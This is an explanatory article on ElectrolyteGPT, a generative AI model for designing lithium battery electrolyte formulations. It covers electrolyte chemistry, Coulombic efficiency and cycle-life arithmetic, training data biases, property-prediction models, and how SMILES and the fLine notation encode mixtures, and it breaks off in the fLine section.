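# How ElectrolyteGPT generates complete battery electrolyte formulations

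## What a battery electrolyte does and what ElectrolyteGPT was built to design

ElectrolyteGPT is a generative AI model from Chibueze Amanchukwu's laboratory at the University of Chicago that proposes recipes for battery electrolytes, the ion-conducting liquids between a battery's electrodes. Kim, Wang and colleagues described it in *Generative Electrolyte Solvent and Formulation Discovery*, published in the chemistry journal JACS Au on 9 April 2026. The model is a transformer, a neural network that predicts the next piece of a sequence from the pieces before it. Given desired property values, it generates either a new solvent molecule or a whole formulation, which specifies the components and their ratios and concentrations. The team made and tested some of the generated solvents and mixtures. According to the paper's abstract, these met the desired requirements and enabled "long-term cycling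 in energy-dense anode-free lithium metal batteries". Amanchukwu was more guarded in the university's late-May announcement, UChicago News' *“ElectrolyteGPT” can generate new formulations for battery development*, saying that several compositions performed "on par with the state of the art". The long-term goal is still to beat it.

### The parts of a lithium cell

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes, a porous plastic separator that keeps them from touching, and a liquid electrolyte that soaks all three. The positive electrode, or cathode, is usually a metal oxide or phosphate with lithium in its crystal lattice. The negative electrode, or anode, is usually graphite. Each sits on a thin metal foil called a current collector, which is aluminium on the positive side and copper on the negative. Charging pulls lithium ions out of the positive electrode. The ions move through the electrolyte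 and lodge between the carbon layers of the graphite, while electrons travel to the negative electrode through the charger. On discharge both flows reverse, and the electrons power a device. The electrolyte has to carry ions and block electrons, because a liquid that conducted electrons would discharge the cell internally.

A typical electrolyte contains one mole of lithium hexafluorophosphate (LiPF6) per litre of a blend of ethylene carbonate and a linear carbonate such as ethyl methyl carbonate, often in a ratio of about 3 to 7 by weight. The salt, LiPF6, splits into positive lithium ions and negative hexafluorophosphate ions, without which the liquid would carry almost no current. It also helps protect the aluminium foil from corrosion. However, it decomposes when hot and reacts with traces of water to form hydrofluoric acid. Manufacturers keep using it because it is good enough in every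 respect, whereas the alternatives tend to excel in one and fail in another. Lithium difluoro(oxalato)borate, for instance, withstands heat better and builds better surface films, but it conducts poorly in carbonate solvents.

The solvent has to pull the salt's ions apart and let them move. Ethylene carbonate, a small ring-shaped molecule whose charge is distributed very unevenly, is very good at separating ions, but it melts at about 36 °C, so it is solid at room temperature. Linear carbonates are runny liquids that separate ions poorly. Mixing the two makes a liquid that flows and conducts ions.

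During the first charge, ethylene carbonate also breaks down on the graphite surface and leaves a thin film, the solid electrolyte interphase (SEI). Chemists did not design this reaction into the solvent, but lithium-ion batteries depend on it. The film lets lithium ions through but blocks electrons, so the breakdown nearly stops once the film has formed. Additives, typically a few per cent of the liquid or less, mostly control this breakdown. Vinylene carbonate and fluoroethylene carbonate react before the main solvent and form a tougher film. Other additives remove water or make the liquid harder to ignite.

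### Four properties that define a good electrolyte

The Chicago team set standards for four properties in particular, according to UChicago News: ionic conductivity, oxidative stability, Coulombic efficiency and viscosity.

Ionic conductivity is how readily a liquid carries current by moving ions. A liquid with resistance R that fills the gap between two plates of area A, a distance L apart, has a conductivity of L/(R × A), usually given in millisiemens per centimetre (mS/cm). The ordinary carbonate recipe has a conductivity of about 10 mS/cm at room temperature, compared with about 50 for seawater. Low conductivity wastes voltage at high currents, and in a graphite cell under fast charge it can cause lithium to plate onto the graphite as metal instead of entering it. Adding salt supplies more ions, but it also thickens the liquid and causes more ions to pair up, so conductivity in carbonate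 blends peaks near one mole of salt per litre and then declines.

Viscosity is a liquid's resistance to flow, measured in millipascal-seconds (mPa·s). Water at room temperature is just under 1 mPa·s, and the ordinary electrolyte is roughly 3 to 4 mPa·s. The drag on a small sphere moving through a liquid is proportional to viscosity, so doubling the viscosity roughly halves the speed of the ions. A thick liquid is also slow to wet the pores of the separator and the electrodes, and ions can't move through any patches left dry.

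An electrolyte's oxidative stability is the highest voltage it withstands at the positive electrode before it breaks down. Battery chemists quote it in volts against a lithium reference. In practice, carbonate blends are stable up to about 4.3 to 4.5 V, while ethers, another common family of solvents, often break down at about 4 V. A cell with a nickel-rich oxide cathode charges to 4.2 V or more, so an ordinary ether would tend to break down in it. The same ether would remain stable beside a lithium iron phosphate cathode, which needs only about 3.6 V.

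Coulombic efficiency (CE) is the share of the charge put into a cell that comes back on discharge. After its first few cycles, a good graphite cell returns more than 99.9%. Lithium metal in the ordinary carbonate electrolyte usually returns well under 99%, though by the early 2020s the best liquid electrolytes for lithium metal had reached about 99.5%. Unlike the other three properties, CE describes a liquid and an electrode together, at a particular current and temperature. This makes it slower to measure and harder to predict than properties of the liquid alone, such as conductivity and viscosity, which a chemist can measure in a beaker.

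Improving one of these properties often worsens another. Ethers are more compatible with lithium metal than carbonates are, so they raise CE, but they oxidise at lower voltages. Adding fluorine atoms to a solvent often makes it more resistant to oxidation, but weakens its binding to lithium ions and lowers conductivity. Very high salt concentrations can improve both CE and oxidative stability, but they make the liquid very viscous. Kim and colleagues say these conflicts and the vast number of possible compositions are why electrolyte design limits how quickly new battery chemistries can be developed. The conflicts are also a reason to design the mixture as a whole. A solvent that is too viscous by itself may work very well as 30% of a blend, but a ranking of pure solvents would exclude it.

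### Lithium metal and anode-free cells

In a battery, graphite serves only to hold lithium. It stores at most 372 milliampere-hours per gram, while lithium metal stores 3,860, according to *Anode-Free Batteries*, a review by Nikodimos, Shitaw and colleagues (2026). One ampere-hour of charge therefore needs about 2.7 grams of graphite or about a quarter of a gram of lithium. The gain is smaller for a whole cell, which still needs a cathode, foils and electrolyte. The review gives about 250 watt-hours per kilogram for conventional cells and about 440 for cells that pair lithium metal with a transition metal oxide. In an earlier abstract from Amanchukwu's laboratory, Kumar, Vu and colleagues write of doubling today's energy density, slightly more than the review's figures imply. They add that no suitable electrolyte exists for such cells.

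A conventional lithium metal cell starts life with a sheet of lithium foil, generally thicker than the cell needs, and the surplus eats into the energy advantage. An anode-free lithium metal battery leaves the foil out. On the negative side the factory installs only a bare current collector, usually copper. All the lithium arrives inside the cathode. During the first charge the ions cross the electrolyte, pick up electrons at the copper and settle there as metal:

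Li⁺ + e⁻ → Li

On discharge, the metal dissolves and the ions return to the cathode. Nikodimos and colleagues point out that the name is a little misleading, because an anode forms after the cell is assembled. Leaving it out at assembly saves weight, and the manufacturer avoids handling very thin sheets of a highly reactive metal.

The weak point is the contact between lithium and the liquid electrolyte. Fresh lithium reacts with practically every organic solvent, forming a protective film. On graphite, this film covers a material that swells only modestly, but on bare copper, the lithium beneath it grows and vanishes with every cycle. The film cracks and exposes new metal, which reacts to form more film, using up both lithium and electrolyte. Lithium also tends to plate as moss or needles. When a needle dissolves near its base first, the rest loses electrical contact and becomes what battery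 researchers call dead lithium, metal that the cell can no longer use.

How much goes to waste depends heavily on the shape of the deposit. In an experiment that Nikodimos and colleagues describe, Pei and colleagues plated lithium onto copper at various currents and examined the results under an electron microscope. The higher the overpotential (the extra voltage needed to drive the deposition), the smaller the first specks of lithium. Small specks have a lot of surface for their mass, so they use up electrolyte faster. The reviewers' own group measured electrolyte breakdown during plating at constant voltage and found that its rate constant rose with overpotential and fell when the electrolyte contained fluoroethylene carbonate.

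Poor ion transport also lowers CE, even where the chemistry of the film is good. If the surface consumes ions faster than the liquid can deliver them, the liquid next to the metal runs short of lithium. Any bump that reaches the lithium-rich liquid farther out then grows faster than its surroundings and may become a dendrite, a branching filament that can pierce the separator and short the cell. Good transport doesn't make up for a bad film, though, which is why the ordinary carbonate electrolyte performs badly on lithium metal even though it conducts well.

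### The arithmetic of lithium loss

An anode-free cell has no spare lithium, so whatever it loses in one cycle is missing from the next. If every cycle returns a fraction CE of the lithium plated, the capacity left after n cycles is roughly

capacity after n cycles ≈ starting capacity × CEⁿ

A cell with a CE of 99% keeps about 37% of its capacity after 100 cycles (0.99^100 ≈ 0.366), while one with a CE of 99.9% keeps about 90%. A battery is commonly considered to have reached the end of its life when it holds 80% of its original capacity. To last 200 cycles by that definition, a cell needs a CE of about 99.89% (0.8^(1/200)).

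| CE | Capacity left after 100 cycles | Capacity left after 200 cycles | Cycles completed before falling below 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 13% | 22 |
| 99.5% | 61% | 37% | 44 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 2,231 |

Battery life depends on the distance from 100%, so going from 99% to 99.9% makes a battery last ten times as long. By this formula, an anode-free phone battery at 99.5%, a level that took years of research to reach, would last about six weeks with daily charging.

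Spare lithium hides this capacity loss. Suppose a cell carries a reserve of s times the capacity it cycles. Each cycle uses up a share 1 − CE of the cycled capacity, so the reserve lasts about s/(1 − CE) cycles, and the cell shows hardly any fade until it runs out. With a reserve of twice the cycled capacity and a CE of 99%, the cell stays near full capacity for 200 cycles, by which point an anode-free cell with the same electrolyte would be down to 13%. Nikodimos and colleagues therefore list more accurate performance evaluation as an advantage of the anode-free design. "Long-term cycling" is also stronger evidence of a good electrolyte in an anode-free cell than in one with thick lithium foil.

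The formula is still only a rough guide. It assumes that CE is the same in every cycle, which is rarely true. The first cycle loses much more lithium than later ones because the initial films are forming. CE then often improves for a while before dropping as the electrolyte runs low. Some cathodes cannot take back all the lithium they released in the first charge, and the leftover metal stays on the copper as a small reserve, so the cell lasts longer than predicted. Dead lithium sometimes reconnects, which also extends the cell's life. A cell can also lose capacity sooner than predicted because its resistance rises or its cathode degrades, even with plenty of lithium still in circulation, or it can short-circuit and fail suddenly.

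A subtler problem is that CE measures charge, whereas the formula is used to track lithium. When the electrolyte oxidises at the positive electrode, the reaction uses some of the charging current, so the measured CE falls even though no lithium is lost. The reverse error also occurs when laboratories measure the CE of lithium metal in a test cell with spare lithium, then apply the figure to a full cell that runs at different currents and voltages. For these reasons, an electrolyte with a measured CE of 99.5% may last well over 44 cycles in a real anode-free cell, or fewer.

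### The size of the search

Nobody has a firm count of the molecules that might work in a battery electrolyte. The usual figure, which UChicago News repeats, is 10^60 potential molecules. *Application of Transformers in Cheminformatics*, a review of transformer models in chemistry, gives that number as the top of a range, 10^23 to 10^60, for possible drug-like molecules. Electrolyte solvents are generally much smaller than drug molecules. They also have to be liquid or dissolve easily, and to survive next to lithium, and each of these requirements rules out a great many candidates. Even the low end of the range is far too many to test, since a laboratory testing one molecule every second would need about 3 × 10^15 years to get through 10^23 of them.

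Mixing molecules greatly increases the number of candidates. Henry Zhang, a doctoral student who built a model for predicting the properties of molecular mixtures, says in Northwestern Engineering's *AI algorithm identifies high performing electrolytes for batteries* (2024) that picking three molecules out of 200 gives more than a million possible candidates. The exact count is 1,313,400. If the shares of the three vary in steps of 10%, with every molecule present, each combination can be mixed in 36 ways, which raises the total to about 47 million. Adding one of ten salts at one of five concentrations brings it above 2.3 billion. A robot that tested a hundred mixtures a day would need about 65,000 years to test them all, even with no new molecules added to the original 200. Second salts, additives and changes of temperature would multiply the number again.

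By comparison, battery chemists have explored about a thousand solvents, mostly by trial and error and by making small changes to molecules that already worked well. Deerattrakul, Duangdangchote and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Electrolyte Discovery Using Generative Models and Molecular Dynamics Simulations*, also say that reliance on historical solvent libraries and human intuition has limited the search. A variation on a known solvent is likely to dissolve salt, and somebody probably knows how to make it, but this approach keeps the search close to molecules chemists already know.

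Much of the earlier computational work speeds up the old procedure. A person or program lists candidates, a model predicts the properties of each, and researchers test the best in the laboratory. With ElectrolyteGPT, researchers instead specify the properties they want, and the model generates candidates to match, a method known as conditional generation. It writes whole mixtures in fLine, the team's own line notation, which records molecules, ratios, concentrations and temperature.

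ElectrolyteGPT learns patterns from a comparatively tiny set of known electrolytes and writes new entries in the same style, which people then have to make and test. It never examines most of the possible electrolytes. Some press coverage blurred the difference between the data the model learns from and the full range of possibilities. The summary line of Рефагі (2026), *Щоб винайти ідеальний акумулятор не вистачить життя, але вчені знайшли спосіб*, an article for the Ukrainian magazine Focus, said incorrectly that scientists had built the chatbot to analyse more data than there are stars in the observable universe.

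## Choosing the property targets and collecting the data

Before using a generative model to design an electrolyte, researchers have to choose target values that a real liquid could meet and collect data on enough known electrolytes to train the model. Many liquids conduct well or withstand high voltages, but few do both and also protect lithium metal. In Dailing's *A Big Data approach for battery electrolytes*, an article for the University of Chicago's engineering school, Amanchukwu says that "the champion molecule in one property is not the champion molecule in another."

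### Why the targets conflict

Conductivity depends on how many ions can move and how fast they go. For a given salt and solvent,

κ = c × Λ

where κ is the conductivity, c the concentration of salt and Λ (the molar conductivity) the contribution of each mole of salt. Thickening and ion pairing make Λ fall as c rises. Suppose, as a rough model, that it falls exponentially, with a constant c* that depends on the salt and solvent:

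κ = Λ₀ × c × e^(−c/c*)

Conductivity peaks at c = c*, where its derivative is zero. If c* is 1 mol/L, which is about right for carbonate blends, conductivity is 82% of its peak at 0.5 mol/L, 83% at 1.75 mol/L, and only 20% at 4 mol/L. A target of about 82% of the peak therefore fits both a dilute, runny version of a recipe and a concentrated, thick one. The researcher has to add a second target, such as viscosity or CE, to specify which one they want.

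The choice of solvent involves a similar trade-off. In solution, each lithium ion is surrounded by a shell of solvent molecules, negative ions from the salt, or both. A solvent that binds lithium strongly keeps the negative ions out of this shell, so more ions are free to carry current. But the solvent travels with the lithium to the electrode and breaks down there, and the film it leaves usually protects lithium metal poorly. A solvent that binds lithium weakly lets negative ions into the shell, and they break down at the surface instead. If they contain fluorine, they tend to leave a film rich in lithium fluoride, on which lithium deposits more evenly. In *LLMB*, a study that combined automated reading of battery papers with experiments, Lee, Woo and colleagues (2026) tested diethyl ether, which binds lithium weakly. The negative ions formed a thin film, the lithium grew as well-formed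 crystals, and the cells cycled better. But lithium ions paired with negative ions carry little current, and a solvent that binds lithium too weakly hardly dissolves the salt.

Kumar, Wang and Amanchukwu (2026) measured both effects in *Using electrolyte solvent embeddings to guide battery electrolyte discovery*. They tried to dissolve one mole per litre of lithium bis(fluorosulfonyl)amide (LiFSA), a common salt in lithium metal research, in each of fifteen candidate solvents. One ether, which they abbreviate DPE, dissolved only 0.04 moles per litre. A similar ether, 1-ethoxy-2-methylpropane (EMP), split into two layers at one mole per litre but formed a uniform liquid at two. On lithium metal, that liquid had a CE of 98.84%, the highest of the set.

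The two ethers look almost alike in calculations. The value at the most negative point on a molecule's surface, which measures how strongly the molecule attracts positive ions, was −148.0 kilojoules per mole for DPE and −152.6 for EMP, a difference of 3%. This measure was consistent with the difference between the two ethers, but neither it nor the calculated binding energy between solvent and lithium explained the solubility results for all fifteen solvents. The binding energy also failed to predict CE. Weak binding often helps, but nobody can yet express this as a reliable numerical rule.

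Changing the mixture eased the conflict. With four moles of salt per litre in EMP, CE rose to 99.14%. The team then added a diluent, a fluorinated ether that hardly binds lithium. It thins the liquid but leaves the salt-rich clusters mostly intact, so the lithium ions still have negative ions as neighbours. With the diluent, CE reached 99.28% with only 1.48 moles of salt per litre overall. By the compounding formula for anode-free cells, raising CE from 98.84% to 99.28% increases the number of cycles before capacity falls below 80% from 19 to 30.

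Targets should be values that could occur together in one electrolyte. The highest recorded conductivity and the highest recorded CE come from different electrolytes. Nobody has made an electrolyte with both, so a model trained on known electrolytes has no examples near that combination.

### Electrolytomics: predicting properties before generating molecules

Amanchukwu's laboratory first built models to predict the properties of molecules that had already been described. Kumar and colleagues published this work as *Electrolytomics* in *Chemistry of Materials* in April 2025. The models predicted conductivity, oxidative stability and Coulombic efficiency (CE).

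The data came from about 250 papers spanning more than fifty years, and the team had been entering it by hand since 2020, according to Dailing. Much of this work was needed because journals usually present the numbers in charts, and most language models trained on papers take in only the text. In 2025 Amanchukwu said that even current models struggled to extract data from images. The resulting collection covers thousands of electrolytes and includes what Kumar and colleagues call the largest experimental dataset of conductivities for small-molecule liquid electrolytes.

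For conductivity and oxidative stability, the team used Chemprop, an open-source neural network that treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. The network starts with numbers that represent basic facts about each atom and bond, such as the element and the type of bond. It then passes information along the bonds in several rounds, so that each atom's numbers also reflect its surroundings. Finally, it combines the atoms' numbers into one description of the molecule and uses that to predict the property.

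The CE dataset held only 53 different solvents, which a large network could easily memorise without learning anything general. The team therefore used a simpler method for CE, partial least squares regression, which looks for a few combinations of molecular features that vary most closely with CE and fits a linear relationship to them. The project's code repository, *Electrolytomics*, posted by ritesh001, also contains models based on decision trees and the raw data for each property.

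The models also differ in their inputs. Kumar and colleagues gave the conductivity model a salt, a concentration and a temperature as well as the solvent, according to a supplement to the 2026 solvent study. For CE, they also specified the current density and the test procedure. The oxidative stability model took only the solvent's structure, so it predicts the same voltage limit for dilute and very concentrated solutions, even though extra salt can raise the limit considerably.

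To rank molecules on all three properties at once, the team combined the predictions into a single number, the electrolyte score or eScore. Because the properties have different units, any such score must first put them on a common scale. The method of combining them can then change the ranking. Suppose one solvent scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 out of 1, while another scores 0.6 on all three. A plain average ranks the first solvent higher, 0.63 to 0.60, but the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) ranks it lower, 0.43 to 0.60. The geometric mean suits batteries better, because an electrolyte's excellent conductivity doesn't make up for destroying lithium.

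The eScore probably works more like a product or a set of thresholds than an average. Kumar and colleagues used it to separate molecules that scored zero from the rest, and an average of three positive predictions would almost never be exactly zero. They write in their supplement that they removed the molecules with non-zero scores. This looks like a slip, because they aimed to keep the promising ones.

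The published abstract describes the conductivity models as "highly accurate" and their results as similar to those of molecular dynamics, a method that simulates the motion of every atom in a small volume of liquid. The earlier preprint, Kumar, Vu and colleagues' *Electrolytomics* (2024), claimed that the models outperformed these simulations. Even matching them is useful, because simulating one mixture can take hours or days, whereas a trained model can evaluate thousands of molecules in minutes.

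Dailing reports that the team tested the models on molecules absent from the training data, and that they predicted well when a molecule resembled something in that data and poorly when it didn't. Splitting the measurements at random can hide this weakness. The same solvent may appear in the training set at half a mole of salt and in the test set at one mole, so the model only has to fill in a gap. Holding out every measurement of a solvent is a harder test, and holding out a whole chemical family is harder still. The harder tests are the relevant ones for this team, whose goal, Amanchukwu told Dailing, was to find molecules quite unlike those the models had trained on.

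Still, the screening found a new solvent. According to the abstract, its electrolyte conducts more than 1 mS/cm, remains stable up to 6 V, and works in anode-free cells and in lithium-ion cells at extreme temperatures. The 1 mS/cm threshold is a tenth of the ordinary carbonate electrolyte's conductivity. In the 2026 solvent study, Kumar and colleagues list ethanesulfonyl fluoride among the best-performing solvents, with CE above 99%, and cite *Electrolytomics* for it.

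That study also tested the models in practice. The team began with about 134 million entries from eMolecules and PubChem, two repositories that serve mainly drug discovery. They removed molecules with chemical groups unsuitable for lithium batteries, which left about 175,000, then used the three models and the eScore to narrow these to 59,851. Of those, 3,880 were for sale, and the team chose fifteen, partly for variety and partly by price and delivery time. Only nine of the fifteen dissolved at least one mole of LiFSA per litre, so the model's conductivity predictions for the other six were for solutions that cannot be made.

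### ElectrolyteGPT's training data

A generator needs many examples of molecules or mixtures to learn what a plausible one looks like. It also needs property values, called labels, for at least some of them to learn how structure relates to performance. Millions of unlabelled molecules are available, but someone has to mix and test a liquid to get each measured label.

Kim and colleagues began by curating an "electrolyte-relevant database". Amanchukwu told UChicago News that most existing molecular generators learned from collections built for drug discovery, so they produce drug-like molecules. The team instead assembled compounds relevant to electrolytes "so that the GPT model only knows about electrolytes". When asked for new solvents, the model produces compounds that look as though they could be electrolytes.

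The reason lies in how such models learn. A transformer that writes molecules as text assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, given the symbols so far. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole molecule:

P(molecule) = P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁) × P(s₃ | s₁, s₂) × …

Training adjusts the model to make the molecules in its data as probable as possible. Since the probabilities of all possible strings add up to one, everything unlike the data becomes improbable. A model trained on drugs therefore generates drug-like molecules, as it should.

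Drugs make poor battery solvents. A typical drug molecule weighs several times as much as a common electrolyte solvent and is solid at room temperature. Many drugs also carry hydroxyl groups (an oxygen bonded to a hydrogen), which help them dissolve in water and bind to proteins. Lithium metal reacts with the hydrogen in these groups and releases gas. Only one molecule in about 770 from the two repositories survived the removal of unsuitable groups, which gives a rough idea of the mismatch. If a generator imitated those collections, nearly all the molecules it produced would be obviously unsuitable for electrolytes.

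Asking the model for particular property values doesn't solve this. By Bayes' rule,

P(molecule | target) ∝ P(target | molecule) × P(molecule)

so the target only shifts weight among molecules that the model already considers plausible. If the training data contained almost no small, stable ethers, P(molecule) for such an ether is tiny, and even an excellent match to the target may not make up for it. With a curated dataset, P(molecule) is much higher for likely solvents. But the same curation makes it less likely that the model will propose something from a chemical family that its curators left out.

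Zhang, Mercado and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion about drug-like data in *Unlocking the Chemical Space for Rechargeable Batteries with a Generative Solvent Design System*. They built a dataset of 115,756 battery-relevant molecules before tuning their own generator, and used separate models to predict viscosity, melting point and other properties of the molecules it produced. Kim and colleagues do not state in their abstract how large ElectrolyteGPT's database is or what share of its property labels came from measurements.

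That share affects what the targets mean. A generator trained only on laboratory measurements learns to produce electrolytes with a conductivity of 10 mS/cm from liquids that really conduct that well, whereas one trained on another model's predictions learns to produce liquids for which that model would predict 10 mS/cm. If the predictor overrates sulfur compounds, the generator will produce more of them, and they will look like successes when checked with the same predictor. But predictions can fill gaps that would take decades to fill by measurement, so training often requires a mixture of the two. Researchers can limit the damage by marking which labels are predictions and by testing candidates in the laboratory.

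### How the data mislead

Chemists usually publish recipes that worked, and Kumar and colleagues name the lack of negative data as one of the field's biases. Of their own fifteen solvents, a journal reader would normally see only EMP. Six dissolved too little salt, and three others, which contained chlorine, reacted with lithium. Another seems to have let the lithium grow into branching filaments that partly short-circuited the cell. Three acetals, which are related to ethers, had CEs between about 89% and 96%, but their solutions changed colour within a month.

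One of the failures, ethanesulfonyl chloride, differs by a single atom from ethanesulfonyl fluoride, the solvent from *Electrolytomics* with a CE above 99%. It has chlorine in place of fluorine, and the two molecules sat very close together on the team's map of similar molecules. All three test cells with the chloride had a CE below 70%, because the bond between sulfur and chlorine breaks much more easily on lithium. Chemists call such a large difference between similar molecules an activity cliff. A model trained on the fluoride but not the chloride will tend to rate the chloride highly. A generator trained without failures will suggest, with high confidence, molecules that don't dissolve salt or that react with lithium.

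The same gap affects predictions for mixtures of known molecules. The dataset *Predicted room temperature electrical conductivity of molecular mixtures* (2024) gives predicted conductivities for 11,340 candidate electrolytes, each combining two of 28 small molecules with one of 30 lithium salts. According to its description, the model does not account for whether the salt dissolves. Conductivity measurements come from solutions in which the salt did dissolve, so the training data contains no examples of insoluble combinations.

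Differences in units cause errors that are harder to notice. Some chemists give salt per litre of solution, others per kilogram of solvent, and solvent ratios may be by weight, volume or number of molecules. For example, a blend of 30% ethylene carbonate and 70% ethyl methyl carbonate by weight is about 25% ethylene carbonate by volume and about 34% by number of molecules. If a dataset mixes these conventions, a model will treat this one recipe as three different ones. Lee and colleagues, who collected data from 3,606 papers on lithium metal batteries, had to convert units using molecular weights and densities, and translate the many names for each compound into SMILES.

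Differences in test conditions are harder to correct, because no conversion factor exists for them. CE depends on the current, the temperature, the amount of lithium cycled and the test procedure. Suppose two groups test the same liquid in different ways and report 98.5% and 99.5%. If a model is given only the recipe and trained to minimise squared error, its best prediction is 99.0%, which neither group measured. Including the conditions as inputs helps, as *Electrolytomics* did for CE, but many papers don't report all of them. Voltage limits also depend on the test. A liquid may appear stable up to 6 V in a brief test on a smooth, inert electrode but break down at a lower voltage over months against a porous, reactive cathode. A generator trained on such mixed records may propose candidates that meet a target under one set of conditions but miss it under those that matter to the user.

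CE also has an awkward scale. Most published values for good lithium metal electrolytes fall within a couple of percentage points of 100. A model that predicted 98.5% for every liquid between 97% and 100% would never be wrong by more than 1.5 points, and it would be useless. Since battery life depends on the loss, 1 − CE, researchers can train on its logarithm instead:

−log₁₀(1 − CE)

This gives 2 for a CE of 99% and 3 for 99.9%, so an increase from 99% to 99.9% carries the same weight in the model as one from 90% to 99%.

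The logarithm can't remove noise from the measurements, though. The 98.84% for EMP had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across at least three cells, about the same as the difference between the concentrated (99.14%) and diluted (99.28%) versions of the electrolyte. With data this noisy, a generator given a target of 99.9% may produce much the same liquids as one given a target of 99.5%.

Finally, a few chemical families dominate the data. Kumar and colleagues listed 2,500 possible open-chain ethers with at most six carbon and oxygen atoms, but researchers had tried only 23 of them in lithium metal batteries. The best-known solvents for these batteries are mostly fluorinated ethers, which researchers have generally tested with LiFSA. A model trained on such data can easily attribute high CE to fluorine alone, when part of the effect may come from the salt or from the years chemists have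 spent improving this one family. Given a high CE target, the model will then tend to add fluorine. Yet EMP contains no fluorine, and several fluorinated candidates in the same experiment failed.

Automating more of the literature reading would provide more data, but not necessarily more balanced data. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4 to extract materials and test conditions from text, and a separate program to read the curves in charts. They extracted 15,398 battery cells from the text, but the chart reader recovered curves for only about two thirds of them, partly because it tells curves apart by colour. Matching the two sources left 8,074 cells, and ether and carbonate solvents still dominated, along with a few salts. The team also removed the CE curves from the charts to isolate capacity, so the database is of little use for predicting CE. Only 150 data points were suitable for one model,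 which predicted the initial capacity of cells with nickel-manganese-cobalt cathodes. Its average error was 10.7 milliampere-hours per gram, for cathodes that typically deliver 150 to 200.

### Predicting several properties together

A formulation has to meet all its targets at once, so a single model that predicts them all would be convenient. Such a model could also learn from plentiful measurements to improve its predictions where data are scarce. In *ElectrolyteFM*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how far this works for twelve properties, using 366,825 training records that combine measurements with computed results.

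They first trained a simple model on each property alone and then on each pair of properties. Of the 132 possible transfers from one property to another, 61 reduced the error and 71 increased it. Within a pair, one property's data could help while the other's hurt. For example, adding conductivity data reduced the error for solvent diffusion speed by 17.2%, but adding diffusion data raised the error for conductivity by 17.9%. Properties that conflict in the electrolyte do not necessarily interfere in training, but these results are a reason not to simply pool all the data.

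ElectrolyteFM therefore gives each property its own small network, trained only on that property. Four shared networks learn from all twelve properties, and another component sets how much weight each shared network gets for a particular mixture and property. The model then uses the weighted output of the shared networks to correct the output of the property's own network. The correction starts at zero and grows only as far as it improves the predictions in training.

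This reduced the error by 14.8% compared with the best earlier electrolyte model, averaged over the twelve properties with each error scaled by that property's natural spread. In the results below, R² measures how much of the variation a model accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Property | Average error | R² | Source of the test values |
|---|---|---|---|
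| Conductivity, mixtures like those in training | 0.881 mS/cm | 0.887 | Measured |
| Conductivity, 106 unfamiliar sodium mixtures | 2.592 mS/cm | 0.605 | Measured |
| Viscosity | 91.2 mPa·s | 0.608 | Measured |
| Oxidative stability | 0.217 eV | 0.908 | Calculated |
| Density | 0.0054 g/cm³ | 0.998 | Calculated |

ElectrolyteFM predicts the conductivity of familiar mixtures well enough to distinguish a highly conductive electrolyte from a poorly conductive one, with half the error of the next best model. On sodium electrolytes, which had up to fourteen components and were not in the training data, its error nearly tripled to 2.6 mS/cm, about a quarter of the conductivity of an ordinary carbonate electrolyte. It still did better than its rivals, one of which, MolSets, did much worse than predicting the average. Supplying ElectrolyteFM with sixteen measured sodium mixtures reduced its squared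 error by only about 7%. The results for unfamiliar mixtures better indicate how well such a model would score a generator's output, because a generator is meant to propose mixtures that aren't in the data.

The average viscosity error looks large next to the viscosity of an ordinary electrolyte, which is only 3 or 4 mPa·s, but a few very viscous liquids probably account for much of it. The predictions correlated closely with the measurements (0.978), which suggests that the model ranks liquids well but gets the size of the differences wrong. It could help to choose the less viscous of two mixtures, but whether a mixture meets a target such as "below 5 mPa·s" would need a separate check.

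Yu and colleagues compared the oxidative stability predictions with calculated values, so the R² of 0.908 shows that the model reproduces a calculation but doesn't show that it can predict when a liquid will break down in a cell. Even if the calculated values matched behavior in a cell, the error of 0.217 eV would correspond to roughly 0.2 V, about the width of the voltage range in which carbonate blends begin to fail.

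All twelve properties describe the liquid alone, so they do not include CE. A researcher could use a model like ElectrolyteFM to check three of ElectrolyteGPT's four main targets, but would need a separate model or a cell test for CE.

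## Writing a whole mixture as one line of text

A transformer works on sequences of symbols, so a formulation must be written as a sequence before a model like ElectrolyteGPT can learn from it or generate new formulations. Chemists have long written single molecules as text, but a formulation also needs amounts, and its measured properties depend on temperature.

### Molecules in SMILES

SMILES, short for Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System, is a standard way to write a molecule's structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, and neighbouring letters share a bond. Dimethoxyethane (DME), a common ether solvent, is a chain of four carbons and two oxygens:

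`COCCOC`

SMILES omits most hydrogens because software can infer them. Carbon forms four bonds, and the carbon at each end of DME has only one written bond, so it must carry three hydrogens.

An equals sign marks a double bond, parentheses enclose a branch, and a matching pair of digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Ethylene carbonate is written `C1COC(=O)O1`. The first carbon and the last oxygen both carry a 1, so they bond to each other and form a ring of five atoms, with another oxygen attached outside it.

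Charged atoms go in square brackets, and a dot separates pieces with no bond between them. Sodium chloride is `[Na+].[Cl-]`. The lithium salt LiFSI is

`[Li+].[N-](S(=O)(=O)F)S(=O)(=O)F`

This is a lithium ion followed by a negative ion in which a nitrogen is bonded to two sulfurs, each bonded to two oxygens and a fluorine. Kumar and colleagues abbreviate the same salt as LiFSA. A program that matched names would treat the two names as different salts, even though the structure is identical.

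One molecule can still have several SMILES strings, depending on which atom the writer starts from. `C(OC)COC` is also DME, written from one of the middle carbons. Software applies fixed rules to pick one "canonical" string for each molecule. The rules differ between programs, and *Towards a Universal SMILES representation* proposes a standard method.

According to the same paper, line notations typically hold only a molecule's structure. SMILES can list a mixture's ingredients, separated by dots, but the list is the same whether DME makes up 1% of the liquid or 99%. Repeating molecules could show the proportions, but a mixture of LiFSI, DME and a third component in the ratio 1:1.2:3 would need five copies of the first, six of the second and fifteen of the third. The line would run to hundreds of characters and still not specify the temperature.

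### What fLine adds

fLine extends SMILES with notation for amounts, temperature and what UChicago News calls "the other moving parts" of a mixture. The announcement shows no complete fLine string. The line below is only an illustration of what such a notation has to hold, with made-up separators, order and units:

`[Li+].[N-](S(=O)(=O)F)S(=O)(=O)F 1.5 | COCCOC 1 | FC(F)C(F)(F)COC(F)(F)C(F)F 2.5 | 298`

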